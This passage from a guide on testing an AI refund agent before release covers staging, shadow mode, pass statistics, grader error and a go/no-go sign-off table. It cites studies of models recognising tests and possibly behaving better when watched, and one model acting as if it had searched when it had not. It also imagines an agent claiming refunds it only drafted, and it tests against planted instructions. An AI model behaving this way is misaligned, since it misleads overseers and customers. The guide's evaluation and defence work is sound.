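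The engineer can test these barriers without a language model. A script running in the agent's place should try to open the production database, send an email to an outside address and reach a website that isn't on the list. If any attempt succeeds, nobody should start the agent. The script should run again whenever someone changes the network, because one temporary exception can undo the separation.

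The agent also has to be completely isolated from the correct answers, as Zhu and colleagues advise. If it can open the file containing the expected refund amounts, a high score may only show that it found the file.

### What staging can't reproduce

Differences between staging and production can make test results misleading. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between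 the test setup and production. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Such differences weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If the agent pays twice in staging, the engineer can trace the cause and find out whether production has the same fault. If it never pays twice, the fault may occur only under conditions that staging lacks. The retailer should list known differences, such as the simulated payment provider, beside the results.

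A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. Given one test conversation and one real one, the 12 models in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time.

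The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that this changes their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on what models did. None of this research involved refund agents.

The retailer can make it harder for the agent to recognize the test. Williams and colleagues found that the model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Customers called "Test User 7" or orders that all cost exactly $100 would be similar clues. The testers can use past customers' messages with the personal details removed. They can then ask a separate model to distinguish staging conversations from real ones, and fix any clues it finds.

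Some clues that the agent is being tested will remain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a high-stakes task can itself make a model suspect a test if companies rarely use models for such tasks. Refunds are too ordinary for this to be a big problem, but a message asking the agent to delete 400,000 customers would look like a test. For that case, the retailer should rely on the credential, which blocks the deletion whether or not the model suspects a test.

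A staging test can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Injecting faults helps when the failure has a known trigger. Suppose a timeout occurs in one of every 500 refunds, and the agent pays twice after 30% of timeouts. The retailer would make about 0.6 double refunds a day, and a test of 1,000 ordinary requests could easily contain none. If the testers inject a timeout into each of 100 refunds, they should see about 30 double refunds. Fault injection doesn't help with failures whose trigger nobody has thought of, so the refund limit and the daily cap have to stay in place after the agent passes.

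The last objection is cost. The retailer can avoid the expense of copying every business system, because the test needs only the systems that the agent reads or writes, with a few hundred invented customers. Running the model is fairly cheap. For the 13 agents with a known price, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that all 555 tasks cost between $2.14 and $191, not counting the simulated customer and the grading. Staff time for writing realistic cases will probably cost far more. A company that can't afford the test can still have the agent draft refunds for people to enter.

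### What shadow mode adds

During a shadow-mode trial, staff still handle requests, and the next day someone compares the agent's recorded proposals with what staff did. Where they differ, a person has to decide which was right, because staff make mistakes too.

Shadow mode fills some of the gaps in staging. Requests arrive in their real proportions, with spelling mistakes, missing order numbers and complaints about a promotion that started that morning. The order records haven't been tidied up either. Shadow mode revealed the Vietnamese bank's faulty handling of accented names, which a test with simplified names would have missed.

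The agent still reads live customer data, so the retailer must protect that data as it would in production. The agent's credential should be read-only, because if the retailer relies on the recording software to block every write, a bug in that software could let the agent's writes reach the live system.

In shadow mode, the software records the agent's writes without carrying them out, so testers can't see their effects. Suppose the agent cancels an order and the software replies "cancelled". The agent may then look up the order, find it still open and cancel it again, and the testers can't tell whether it would have done this in production. If the software also fakes the lookup, the retailer is back to running a simulation. Timeouts after a payment, double refunds and parcels shipped too early can't occur in shadow mode.

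Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with coding agents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage they wanted to predict, so they had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had enough information about the original systems, a model trying to pick out the real run was right only about half the time. But a realistic simulated response is not evidence that the real payment system would refuse a second refund.

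Longer conversations are also a problem because the customer answers the staff member's reply, so after the first message the agent is following a conversation it didn't take part in. If the agent would have asked for a photo of the kettle, nobody learns what the customer would have sent. If a dishonest customer changes tactics after a refusal, they are responding to staff, which reveals little about how the agent would cope.

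The retailer should therefore finish the staging tests, then use shadow mode to find requests that staging left out. Testers can remove the personal details from each surprising request, turn it into a new staging case, and see what happens when the agent's writes take effect. Neither method can show how customers will change their behavior once they learn that the agent refunds broken kettles without asking for a photo.

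## How many test runs a pass requires

Suppose the agent handles 47 of 50 test requests correctly. It scores 94%, but another 50 requests would probably give a different score, because the requests would differ and the agent doesn't always act the same way twice. The retailer wants to know the true rate, which is the share the agent would get right over an endless supply of similar requests. A test can only narrow that rate to a likely range. According to *gonogo*, a small open-source tool that turns test scores into release decisions, the 95% interval for a score of 47 out of 50 is 83.8% to 97.9%. If the bar were 90%, the retailer couldn't yet tell whether the agent had met it.

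### What a string of clean runs can show

For a rare failure such as a wrong refund, the simplest test is one that allows none. If the agent makes a wrong refund on a share *p* of requests, the chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The retailer wants this chance to be small for any agent that misses the bar. If it accepts a 5% risk of passing such an agent, it needs:

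(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For the 0.2% bar on wrong refunds, this gives 1,497 clean runs. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the bar, which gives 1,500. The table shows what shorter tests would allow, using the retailer's 1,000 requests a day and $75 per wrong refund:

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Daily loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
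| 13 | 21% | about $15,400 |
| 59 | 5% | $3,750 |
| 299 | 1% | $750 |
| 1,497 | 0.2% | $150 |

These limits hold with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The probability that an agent that passes is within the limit also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes software for testing agents after a change, lists ways these assumptions can fail. Some model providers save responses and return them when the same input arrives again, so 100 runs may contain far fewer than 100 fresh decisions. A provider may also update the model during the test. The engineer should turn off saved responses and keep to one model version where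 the provider allows it.

The table's first row is based on a published case. Maiorano's release gate promoted two builds after each passed all of its 13 tests. The lowest success rate compatible with that result is 0.05^(1/13), or about 79%, just below the gate's 80% bar for task success, and one more pass would have been enough. But the gate also had a 95% bar for safety, which takes 59 safety tests without a failure to support. These were shortened diagnostic runs on an assistant that only colleagues used, so little was at stake. Still, someone who read only the decisions in the log couldn't distinguish these runs from a run of 133 tests, because all were recorded as "promote".

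### When some runs fail

If the test produces a few failures, the retailer can calculate an interval for the true rate. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. With an observed rate *r* over *n* runs, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the agent makes three wrong refunds in 1,500 runs, its true error rate could still be above the bar, even though the observed rate is exactly 0.2%. The confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 0.59%. At the upper end, the retailer would lose about $440 a day, almost three times what the owner agreed to tolerate.

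The retailer could allow one wrong refund at the same 95% confidence with about 2,370 runs, or two with about 3,150. It has to choose how many to allow before testing. If it plans 1,497 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 2,370, a bad agent gets two chances to pass.

A longer test mainly makes good agents more likely to pass. Suppose the agent's true rate is 0.1%, half the bar. It would get through 1,497 runs without a wrong refund only 22% of the time, so the shorter test would usually reject an agent the owner would be happy with. A test of about 9,700 runs that allowed 12 wrong refunds would pass this agent about 82% of the time, and an agent at 0.2% would still pass only 5% of the time. If the engineer is confident that the agent's rate is well below the bar, the shorter test is a reasonable gamble. Otherwise the retailer may spend more on repeated failed tests than on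 one long test.

A ship blocker still stops the release, however many runs the test has.

### Failing the same tasks or failing at random

Two agents that each succeed on 90% of runs can fail in different ways. One might always fail the same tenth of the tasks and always succeed on the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any given task on each run.

Two measures show the difference. As before, pass^k is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability *q*, pass^k is *q*^*k* and pass@k is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Testers then average the results over all tasks:

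| | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |

pass@k is a useful measure when someone can try several times and keep the best result, as a programmer can with code that has automatic tests. The refund agent's first attempt may already have moved money, so a high pass@k is little comfort to the retailer. It needs pass^k.

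The agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to restrict. If those tasks all involve orders paid for partly with a gift card, ordinary software can send every such order to staff, and the agent can handle the rest. This works only if the failing tasks share a feature that software can check for before the agent writes anything. If the failures are random, software can't identify which tasks to send to staff, so the retailer has to limit every write or have a person approve it.

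*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in business work. The team, mostly at Microsoft, built Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays a cooperative customer who holds back some facts until the agent asks. Like the retailer's staging test, the benchmark starts each run from a fresh copy of the records and grades the run by comparing databases. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final reply.

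The team tested 18 models and ran every task 20 times with each, which makes 10,140 runs per model. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
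| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% every time. One successful run therefore gives a company very little evidence that the model will complete a task reliably.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher average pass rate than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra passed all 20 runs on almost three times as many tasks. About 70% of Astra's failed runs were on tasks it never completed, compared with about 35% of Sol's. Astra would therefore be easier to restrict to tasks it can complete, provided the company could recognise the ones it fails. If the company had to use one of them for every kind of task, Sol would complete slightly more of the work.

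The paper also reports pass^20, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 is the share of tasks it passed 20 times out of 20, while most other models' figures come from a formula that also gives some credit for 18 or 19 successes. The counts are therefore a fairer comparison.

These results don't give the retailer an error rate for its own agent. In many failed runs, the agent didn't finish the work, which is less serious than a wrong write. Automatic checks flagged about 6% of the simulated customer's follow-up messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, although two human reviewers each agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The simulated customer also changed its wording from run to run, which caused some of the inconsistency. This makes the test more realistic, because real customers vary their wording too.

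### Why repeating a case doesn't make a new one

The retailer could reach 1,500 runs by writing 100 cases and running each 15 times. If all the runs were clean, the retailer would know that the agent is reliable on those 100 cases, but not that it makes wrong refunds on fewer than 0.2% of requests. Suppose the agent always makes a wrong refund when a customer returns one item from a discounted bundle, and 1% of requests are like this. A set of 100 randomly chosen cases would have a 37% chance of containing no such request, and running the same set even 1,000 times wouldn't change that.

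The Thinkingbox results show that repeated runs of the same tasks can give much less precision than the same number of independent runs. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.91 percentage points for Claude Opus 5's average, which is roughly how much the score would vary if they drew a new set of tasks. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together. If all 10,140 runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.47 points. The test was therefore about as precise as 610 independent runs.

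To support the 0.2% bar, the retailer needs 1,497 different requests, drawn at random from those it actually receives. It gets 1,000 a day, so past messages will supply enough once someone has removed the personal details. Working out the right refund for each is harder. If software can calculate it from the order and the written policy, people only have to check a sample and the unclear cases. If someone has to spend five minutes on every request, the job takes about 125 hours.

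This count should exclude cases the testers chose for their difficulty. A set full of planted instructions and payment timeouts has a different failure rate from ordinary traffic, so the retailer should report its results separately.

Repeated runs are still the right way to measure consistency. The retailer requires 80% of tasks to succeed in all five runs, so each task counts as one result, and running 100 tasks five times each gives 100 results, not 500. If 88 of the 100 tasks succeed in every run, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 82%, which is above the required 80%, so the agent passes.

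### Running the test again until it passes

A 59-run test with no failures allowed is meant to reject agents that fail 5% of the time. Such an agent still has a 4.8% chance of passing (0.95^59). If an engineer runs the full test three times and reports only the best result, that chance rises to 14%, and with ten tries it rises to 39%.

An engineer can submit a lucky pass without being dishonest. Suppose the agent fails on Monday, the engineer suspects a slow server and runs the test again, and on Tuesday everything passes. The second result may be luck. The same problem arises if the engineer tests five versions of the prompt and submits the one with the fewest failures.

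The retailer should therefore count every attempt. It can discard one only for reasons it wrote down in advance, such as a crash of the staging database, and only if the crash is visible in the server's own records. If it wants to allow three attempts from the start, it can keep the total risk at or below 5% by limiting each attempt to a third of that risk, which raises the requirement from 1,497 to 2,046 clean runs per attempt.

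After a real fix, the agent needs to be tested on new cases. Suppose it fails on the discounted bundle, and the engineer adds a sentence about bundles to the prompt. The agent will probably pass the old case now, but that shows only that it can handle the example the engineer was looking at. The retailer should rerun the old cases to confirm the fix, then draw 1,497 new requests to test whether the agent passes. Clean runs from before the fix don't count toward the 1,497 because they came from a different configuration.

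### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, every wrong refund in the test has shown up as a failure, but a grader can miss some. If it catches 80% of them, an agent with a true rate of 0.2% appears to have a rate of only 0.16%. The retailer then needs:

(1 − 0.8 × 0.002)^*n* ≤ 0.05

This raises the requirement from 1,497 clean runs to 1,871. The 80% is an estimate. If the testers gave the grader 100 known wrong refunds and it caught 80, the Wilson interval would run from 71% to 87%. A cautious retailer would use 71%, which raises the requirement to about 2,100 runs.

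Some plausible graders are much worse than this. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 67% of the runs, the agent ended the conversation cleanly, had made at least one write, and had received no explicit error from its last tool call. A grader that treated those three signs as success would have caught only a third of the failures. With such a grader, the retailer would need about 4,600 clean runs, so it would do better to improve the grader, for example by comparing the databases.

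A language model that grades replies can also appear accurate but be useless. In an example from the *gonogo* documentation, the model agrees with people on 90% of 30 cases, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. This happens, for example, when people pass 90% of the cases and the model passes all of them. No number of clean runs scored by such a grader would be enough.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the grader catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good runs, then for a true failure rate *p*:

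share of runs flagged = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the corrected rate:

*p* = (share of runs flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates on a separate set of cases that people have also labelled. The interval for the corrected rate should then include the uncertainty from both that set and the test.

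When failures are as rare as wrong refunds, a small error in *f* can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the grader flags 18 of 1,500 runs, or 1.2%, and has *s* = 80% and *f* = 1%. The corrected rate is 0.25%. But if *f* is really 0.8%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.5%, and if *f* is 1.2%, it is zero. The retailer can avoid this problem by having a person check all 18 flagged runs, which removes the false alarms without the formula. That person should not know how many failures the bar allows. This check doesn't find the failures the grader missed, so the retailer still needs the longer test.

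The grader's error rates may also change when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of labelled cases for several models without a good reason. If a new model writes more confident replies, for example, the grader might miss more of its false claims. If the retailer switches models, people should label some of the new model's runs before anyone trusts the corrected score.

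### Stopping early, and leaving a result undecided

*AgentAssay* uses three verdicts: pass if the whole Wilson interval for the agent's success rate is at or above the bar, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the bar is 85%, the interval after 50 runs is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes.

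Allowing an inconclusive result is better than forcing every result into a pass or a fail, because the engineer then knows to collect more evidence instead of looking for a fault. But *AgentAssay*'s release gate sends inconclusive results to a person, who may approve the release anyway. The retailer should treat an inconclusive result as a no-go for the write permission being tested until it has completed a longer test planned in advance. The *gonogo* software has a similar verdict, "insufficient evidence", and estimates how many cases the test would need.

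*AgentAssay* can also stop a test early, using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The testers choose a good success rate and a bad one, such as 90% and 80%. After each run, the software divides the probability of that result at the bad rate by its probability at the good rate, then adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to a running total. A success adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or −0.12, and a failure adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or +0.69, so one failure offsets almost six successes. If the testers accept a 10% risk of passing an agent with the bad rate and a 5% risk of failing one with the good rate, the agent passes when the total falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to +2.89. An agent with no failures would pass after 20 runs.

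With these settings, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for either agent, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test would need. His worked example gives 52 for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, but the 34 doesn't match the formula.

Bhardwaj compared the methods using four models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The fixed test took 100 runs and cost an average of $0.287, while the sequential test took 22 and cost $0.064, a saving of 78%. However, every run passed, so the running total fell by the same amount each time and the sequential test always stopped after 22 runs. The experiment shows how quickly the method accepts an agent that never fails, but not how well it detects one that has become worse.

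Two other savings in the paper need similar caution. The first comes from comparing patterns in the agent's behaviour, such as which tools it uses and how long its replies are. This method flagged a difference in 86% of comparisons, after about 20 runs each, but nobody had planted a known fault, so it isn't clear whether the differences mattered. The second, a "100%" saving, comes from analysing records of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. Old records can't show how a changed agent will behave, and Bhardwaj agrees that a new version needs new runs. He recommends the methods that need fewer new runs for everyday checks and a fixed-length test for release decisions.

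The retailer can't pass an agent early at the 0.2% bar. If it stopped after 500 clean runs, an agent that makes wrong refunds on 0.2% of requests would have a 37% chance of passing. The retailer can stop after one wrong refund, though, because the test allows none. An agent that makes wrong refunds on 1% of requests would make its first after about 100 runs on average, so stopping there would save almost 1,400 runs. The engineer may still want to continue, to find other faults before fixing anything.

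The retailer must not calculate an ordinary interval after every run and stop as soon as the interval looks good. The 95% confidence level applies to one calculation, made after a number of runs fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly gives a bad agent many chances to look good by luck, just as repeating the whole test does.

### When the runs cost too much

Preparing and checking the test cases may cost more than running the model. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated for their benchmark, 1,497 runs would cost between about $6 and $515, not counting the simulated customer and the grading. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, or about $7,500 to $22,500 in total. His own 7,605 trials cost only $227, but they were much simpler.

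If the retailer can't afford the test, it shouldn't just run a shorter one and keep the same permission. It has better options.

A company can reduce the number of test runs required by limiting how much money the agent can put at risk. Capping refunds at $50 raises the maximum acceptable rate of wrong refunds from 0.2% to about 0.83%, so a pass requires 358 runs without a wrong refund instead of 1,497.

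A company can also enforce a limit in code, so that the result no longer depends on how the agent behaves. Showing that the agent requests a second payment on fewer than one in 10,000 refunds would take about 30,000 clean runs. If the payment system blocks second payments for the same refund, an engineer only has to test that block, which takes an afternoon of scripted requests. This works only for failures that software can recognise, so it can't be used to check whether a customer's photo shows a broken kettle.

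For some writes, neither option is enough, and the retailer should withhold the permission. Suppose the owner decides that the agent may send at most one parcel in 100,000 to the wrong address, because a wrong address could put someone in danger. The retailer would need about 300,000 clean runs on different requests to support that rate. That is 300 days of its traffic, even if every request were an address change. The agent can instead draft address changes for staff to enter, and the retailer can spend its testing budget on refunds.

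## Recording and signing the decision

After testing, the four people at the retailer must turn several thousand results into a yes or no for each permission. They do this in the go/no-go table, whose rows and thresholds they wrote before testing began. Anyone who later asks why the agent was able to send money should find the answer there.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks companies to make this kind of decision in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary and which NIST is now revising. Under the framework's MANAGE 1.1 step, a company determines whether an AI system achieves its intended purpose and whether its deployment should proceed. NIST suggests weighing the system's risks against its benefits and notes that AI may be the wrong solution for a task. MANAGE 1.1 includes no thresholds or designated decision-maker.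 A company could comply with a one-line memo, so the retailer needs something more specific.

### The versions a decision covers

The table's header fixes what the four people are deciding about. The retailer's might look like this, with every entry invented here and in the tables that follow:

| Item | Version |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's release of 12 August, with automatic updates off |
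| Prompt | Version 14 |
| Tools | Order lookup 4.0, refund 2.3, refund draft 1.0, address draft 1.1 |
| Permissions | The agent's own key, $200 per refund, $60,000 a day, only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Refund policy | Edition of 1 August |
| Tests | 7 to 18 September |
| Decision | 21 September |

Beside each version, the engineer records a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes whenever the file changes. Without it, someone could edit the prompt, still call it version 14, and run an untested agent. AGO, the release gate Zeloni and colleagues describe, also stores fingerprints of the test cases and scoring rules, so people can still check an old decision after both have changed. If anything in the header changes, the decision no longer applies and the four people have to reopen it.

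### The table for the refund agent

In the result column, "at least" and "at most" mark lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence. The four people fixed every bar on 1 September unless the table gives another date.

| Action and access level | Dimension | Bar | Test set | Runs | Result and bound | Verdict | Evidence | Owner | Waiver and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds of up to $200 alone | Task success | At least 90% (4 Sept) | Past refund requests, set A | 600 | 558 correct (93%), at least 91% | Pass | Log 1 | Business owner | None |
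| Same | Wrong refunds | At most 0.2% | Past refund requests, set B, all different | 1,500 | None, at most 0.2% | Pass | Log 2 | Business owner | None |
| Same | Double refunds | None | Timeouts | 200 | 1 | Ship blocker | Log 3 | Engineer | Not allowed |
| Same | Consistency | At least 80% of tasks succeed in all five runs | 100 tasks | 500 | 88 tasks, at least 82% | Pass | Log 4 | Engineer | None |
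| Same | Robustness | Success drops by at most 3 points, wrong refunds at most 0.2% | Set B, reworded, with tool faults | 1,500 | Drop of 0.5 points, at most 2; no wrong refunds, at most 0.2% | Pass | Log 5 | Engineer | None |
| Draft refunds for staff to enter | Correct drafts | At least 90% | Past refund requests, set C | 300 | 282 (94%), at least 91% | Pass | Log 6 | Business owner | None |
| Draft address changes for staff to enter | Correct drafts | At least 95% | Past address requests | 300 | 294 (98%), at least 96% | Pass | Log 7 | Business owner | None |
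| Both kinds of draft | Wrong drafts that staff catch | At least 80% | Wrong drafts mixed with good ones | 50 | 46 (92%), at least 83% | Pass | Log 8 | Business owner | None |
| All | Handing over when unsure | At least 98% | Requests reserved for staff | 400 | 398 (99.5%), at least 98.5% | Pass | Log 9 | Security reviewer | None |
| All | Planted instructions | No write follows one | Instructions hidden in notes and messages | 300 | None, at most 1% | Pass | Log 10 | Security reviewer | None |
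| All | Other ship blockers | None | Every run in this table, plus forbidden requests sent straight to the tools | 5,000 forbidden requests | None | Pass | Log 11 | Security reviewer | None |
| All | Recovery | Operator stops the agent within an hour | Drills, one of them at 3 a.m. | 3 | Slowest took 34 minutes | Pass | Log 12 | Operator | None |
| All | Completeness of logs | Testers can reconstruct every write they pick | Random writes | 100 | 100, at least 97% | Pass | Log 13 | Operator | None |
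| All | Latency | 95% of replies within 20 seconds | Replies in a busy hour | 2,000 | 95% within 22 seconds | Miss | Log 14 | Business owner | Until 21 October |
| All | Cost | At most $1 per request | Set A | 600 | $0.62 | Pass | Log 15 | Business owner | None |

The first column lists both the action and the access level, because drafting a refund and paying one carry different risks. The table doesn't include cancelling orders, so the agent gets no permission to do it.

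Recording the date each threshold was set shows whether anyone changed it after seeing results. The owner had planned to require 85% task success, but raised the threshold to 90% on 4 September because staff will have time for only 100 requests a day before the holidays. Testing began three days later, so the results could not have influenced the change.

Test set and runs need separate columns because a large number of runs may cover far fewer cases, as in the consistency row.

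The verdict for most rows depends on the bound rather than the score. For example, the task success row would have failed with 546 correct requests (91%), because its lower bound would have been about 89%.

The evidence column should refer to a record that the agent didn't write. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting agents to work in companies, similarly separates an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what happened. It also separates what the agent attempted from what took effect. In the double-refund test, the agent told the customer about one refund, but the payment system's list shows two, so Log 3 has to include that list.

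The owner is the person who has to fix a failed row or make sure a passed row stays true. This should be a named individual rather than a department, so that there is a specific person to call at night.

### Why one double refund is enough

The double refund looks trivial if judged only by its expected cost. If one refund in 500 times out, the agent encounters two timeouts a day. If it paid twice after one timeout in 200, it would issue one double refund every 100 days, or 75 cents a day at the retailer's average cost. The owner might well want to waive it.

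But log 3 shows that the payment system paid a refund twice, which its limit should have prevented. The engineer finds that the refund tool built each reference from the order number and the date. A request sent at 23:59 and repeated at 00:01 therefore had two references, and the payment system treated them as two refunds. Only one of the 200 test runs crossed midnight. If the payment provider slowed down late on the night of a sale, every refund in progress at midnight could go out twice.

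The retailer reaches a split decision:

| Action and access level | Decision on 21 September |
|---|---|
| Issue refunds of up to $200 alone | No-go, because of the double refund |
| Draft refunds for staff to enter | Go, once the engineer has removed the refund tool and repeated the shared tests |
| Draft address changes for staff to enter | Go, on the same condition, and staff must confirm each new address through the phone number on file |

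*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) explains the condition about the refund tool with its rule for partial releases of files that agents produce, such as reports. If a company blocks one part of a release, it must also block everything that depends on that part, unless it removes the dependence and checks the remainder again. Drafting doesn't need the refund tool, because staff enter the payment themselves. But the shared tests have to run again, because an agent that has lost the tool might behave differently, for example by telling customers that it has refunded them when it has only written a draft.

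### The entry after the fix

The engineer changes the refund tool so that each approved refund keeps one reference for good. The header now lists refund tool 2.4, and the results for version 2.3 no longer support a go. The retest runs from 24 September to 2 October:

| Dimension | Bar | Test set | Runs | Result and bound | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double refunds | None | The 200 old timeouts and 200 new ones | 400 | None, at most 0.7% | Pass | Log 16 |
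| Double refunds around midnight | None (23 Sept) | Pairs of identical requests sent straight to the tool, one on each side of midnight | 10,000 pairs | One payment per pair | Pass | Log 17 |
| Task success | At least 90% | New past requests | 600 | 555 correct (92.5%), at least 90.5% | Pass | Log 18 |
| Wrong refunds | At most 0.2% | New past requests, all different | 1,500 | None, at most 0.2% | Pass | Log 19 |
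| Latency | 95% of replies within 20 seconds | Replies in a busy hour | 2,000 | 95% within 19 seconds | Pass, waiver closed | Log 20 |
| All other rows that apply to issuing refunds | As before | New cases | As before | All bars met | Pass | Logs 21 to 28 |

On 5 October, the four people sign a go decision that lets the agent issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. The 21 September entry stays in the record so that later readers can see that the agent failed at first, and why.

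The retest is convincing because the engineer found the cause and aimed a test at it. The clean timeouts alone wouldn't have been enough, because an unfixed fault that struck one timeout in 200 at random would still leave a test of 200 timeouts clean 37% of the time. The engineer should also run the midnight test on the old refund tool to confirm that the test fails there.

By the earlier estimate of $13,500 a month, the two-week delay costs the retailer about $6,300.

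### Conditions and waivers

A conditional go means the results are good enough, but a condition must also be met before or while the agent uses the permission. For instance, the retailer's staff must confirm each new address by phone, and the permission ends if they stop. Someone has to be able to check that the condition is met, so "staff will be careful" is too vague.

A waiver means that a person accepts, for a limited time, a result that wasn't good enough. The latency waiver might read: "95% of replies take up to 22 seconds instead of 20. Some customers may leave the chat, but no money is at risk. The business owner accepts this until 21 October." If nobody has fixed the delay by then, the permission lapses unless the owner signs again. The person who signs should bear the consequences of the miss, which rules out the engineer here. Ship blockers can't have waivers. NIST also wants companies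 to document the risks they have accepted, and a waiver does this.

Companies sometimes label a waiver "conditional". Tuan and Sanyal use the word for the middle verdict in their release rule, which lets an authorised person approve an agent that missed the higher threshold. Nobody has to meet any condition, so the retailer would record this approval as a waiver with an end date.

The expiry date works better if software enforces it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must collect signed statements that the tests, code review and security scan passed before it can put new software into production. Each statement has an expiry time, and the system rejects the request if any has expired. The retailer could more simply make the agent's key expire on the same day as the waiver.

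### Who signs what

The four signatures should each state something different:

- The engineer signs that the versions in the header are the ones the team tested and the ones that will run.
- The security reviewer signs that the blocker tests ran in full and that the record includes every attempt.
- The operator signs that the alerts and the stop switch work and that someone is on call.
- The business owner signs for the losses the retailer may suffer and makes the final decision.

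Any of the first three can stop the release by refusing to sign, and the owner can't overrule a ship blocker.

By signing, a person confirms that they looked at the evidence and that the statement was true on that date, for those versions. They don't promise that the agent will never make a mistake. If the agent later makes a wrong refund on 0.1% of requests, the signed statement was still true, because the bar allows for that error rate. But an operator who signed for a stop switch that no one had tried is accountable for doing so.

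*Beyond Object Validation* requires an approval to record the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version and its fingerprint, and the time. Nobody may reuse an approval for a different risk unless a written policy allows it. The operator's signature on the stop switch therefore can't count as consent to a possible loss of $60,000 a day.

The table would be worth little without the signature of the engineer who built the agent, since that engineer knows the agent best. But the engineer's signature alone isn't enough, because the engineer wants to see the agent running, and anything they forgot while building it is probably also missing from the tests.

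The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls for "effective challenge", a useful idea that means critical review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. A security reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch lacks independence, and a temporary contractor probably lacks standing. The guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which it considers too new. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervises banks, announces a coming request for information on how banks use such systems.

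NIST wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy. Consulting them is a good way to collect objections, but the retailer still needs one person to decide. In a company too small for four roles, the builder and the person who makes the final decision should at least be different people.

### The Challenger teleconference

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger shows how a signed process can fail. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a solid rocket booster that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reconstructed the previous evening from testimony.

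The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. The coldest O-ring on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and soot had leaked past it. In a teleconference at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, advised against launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch.

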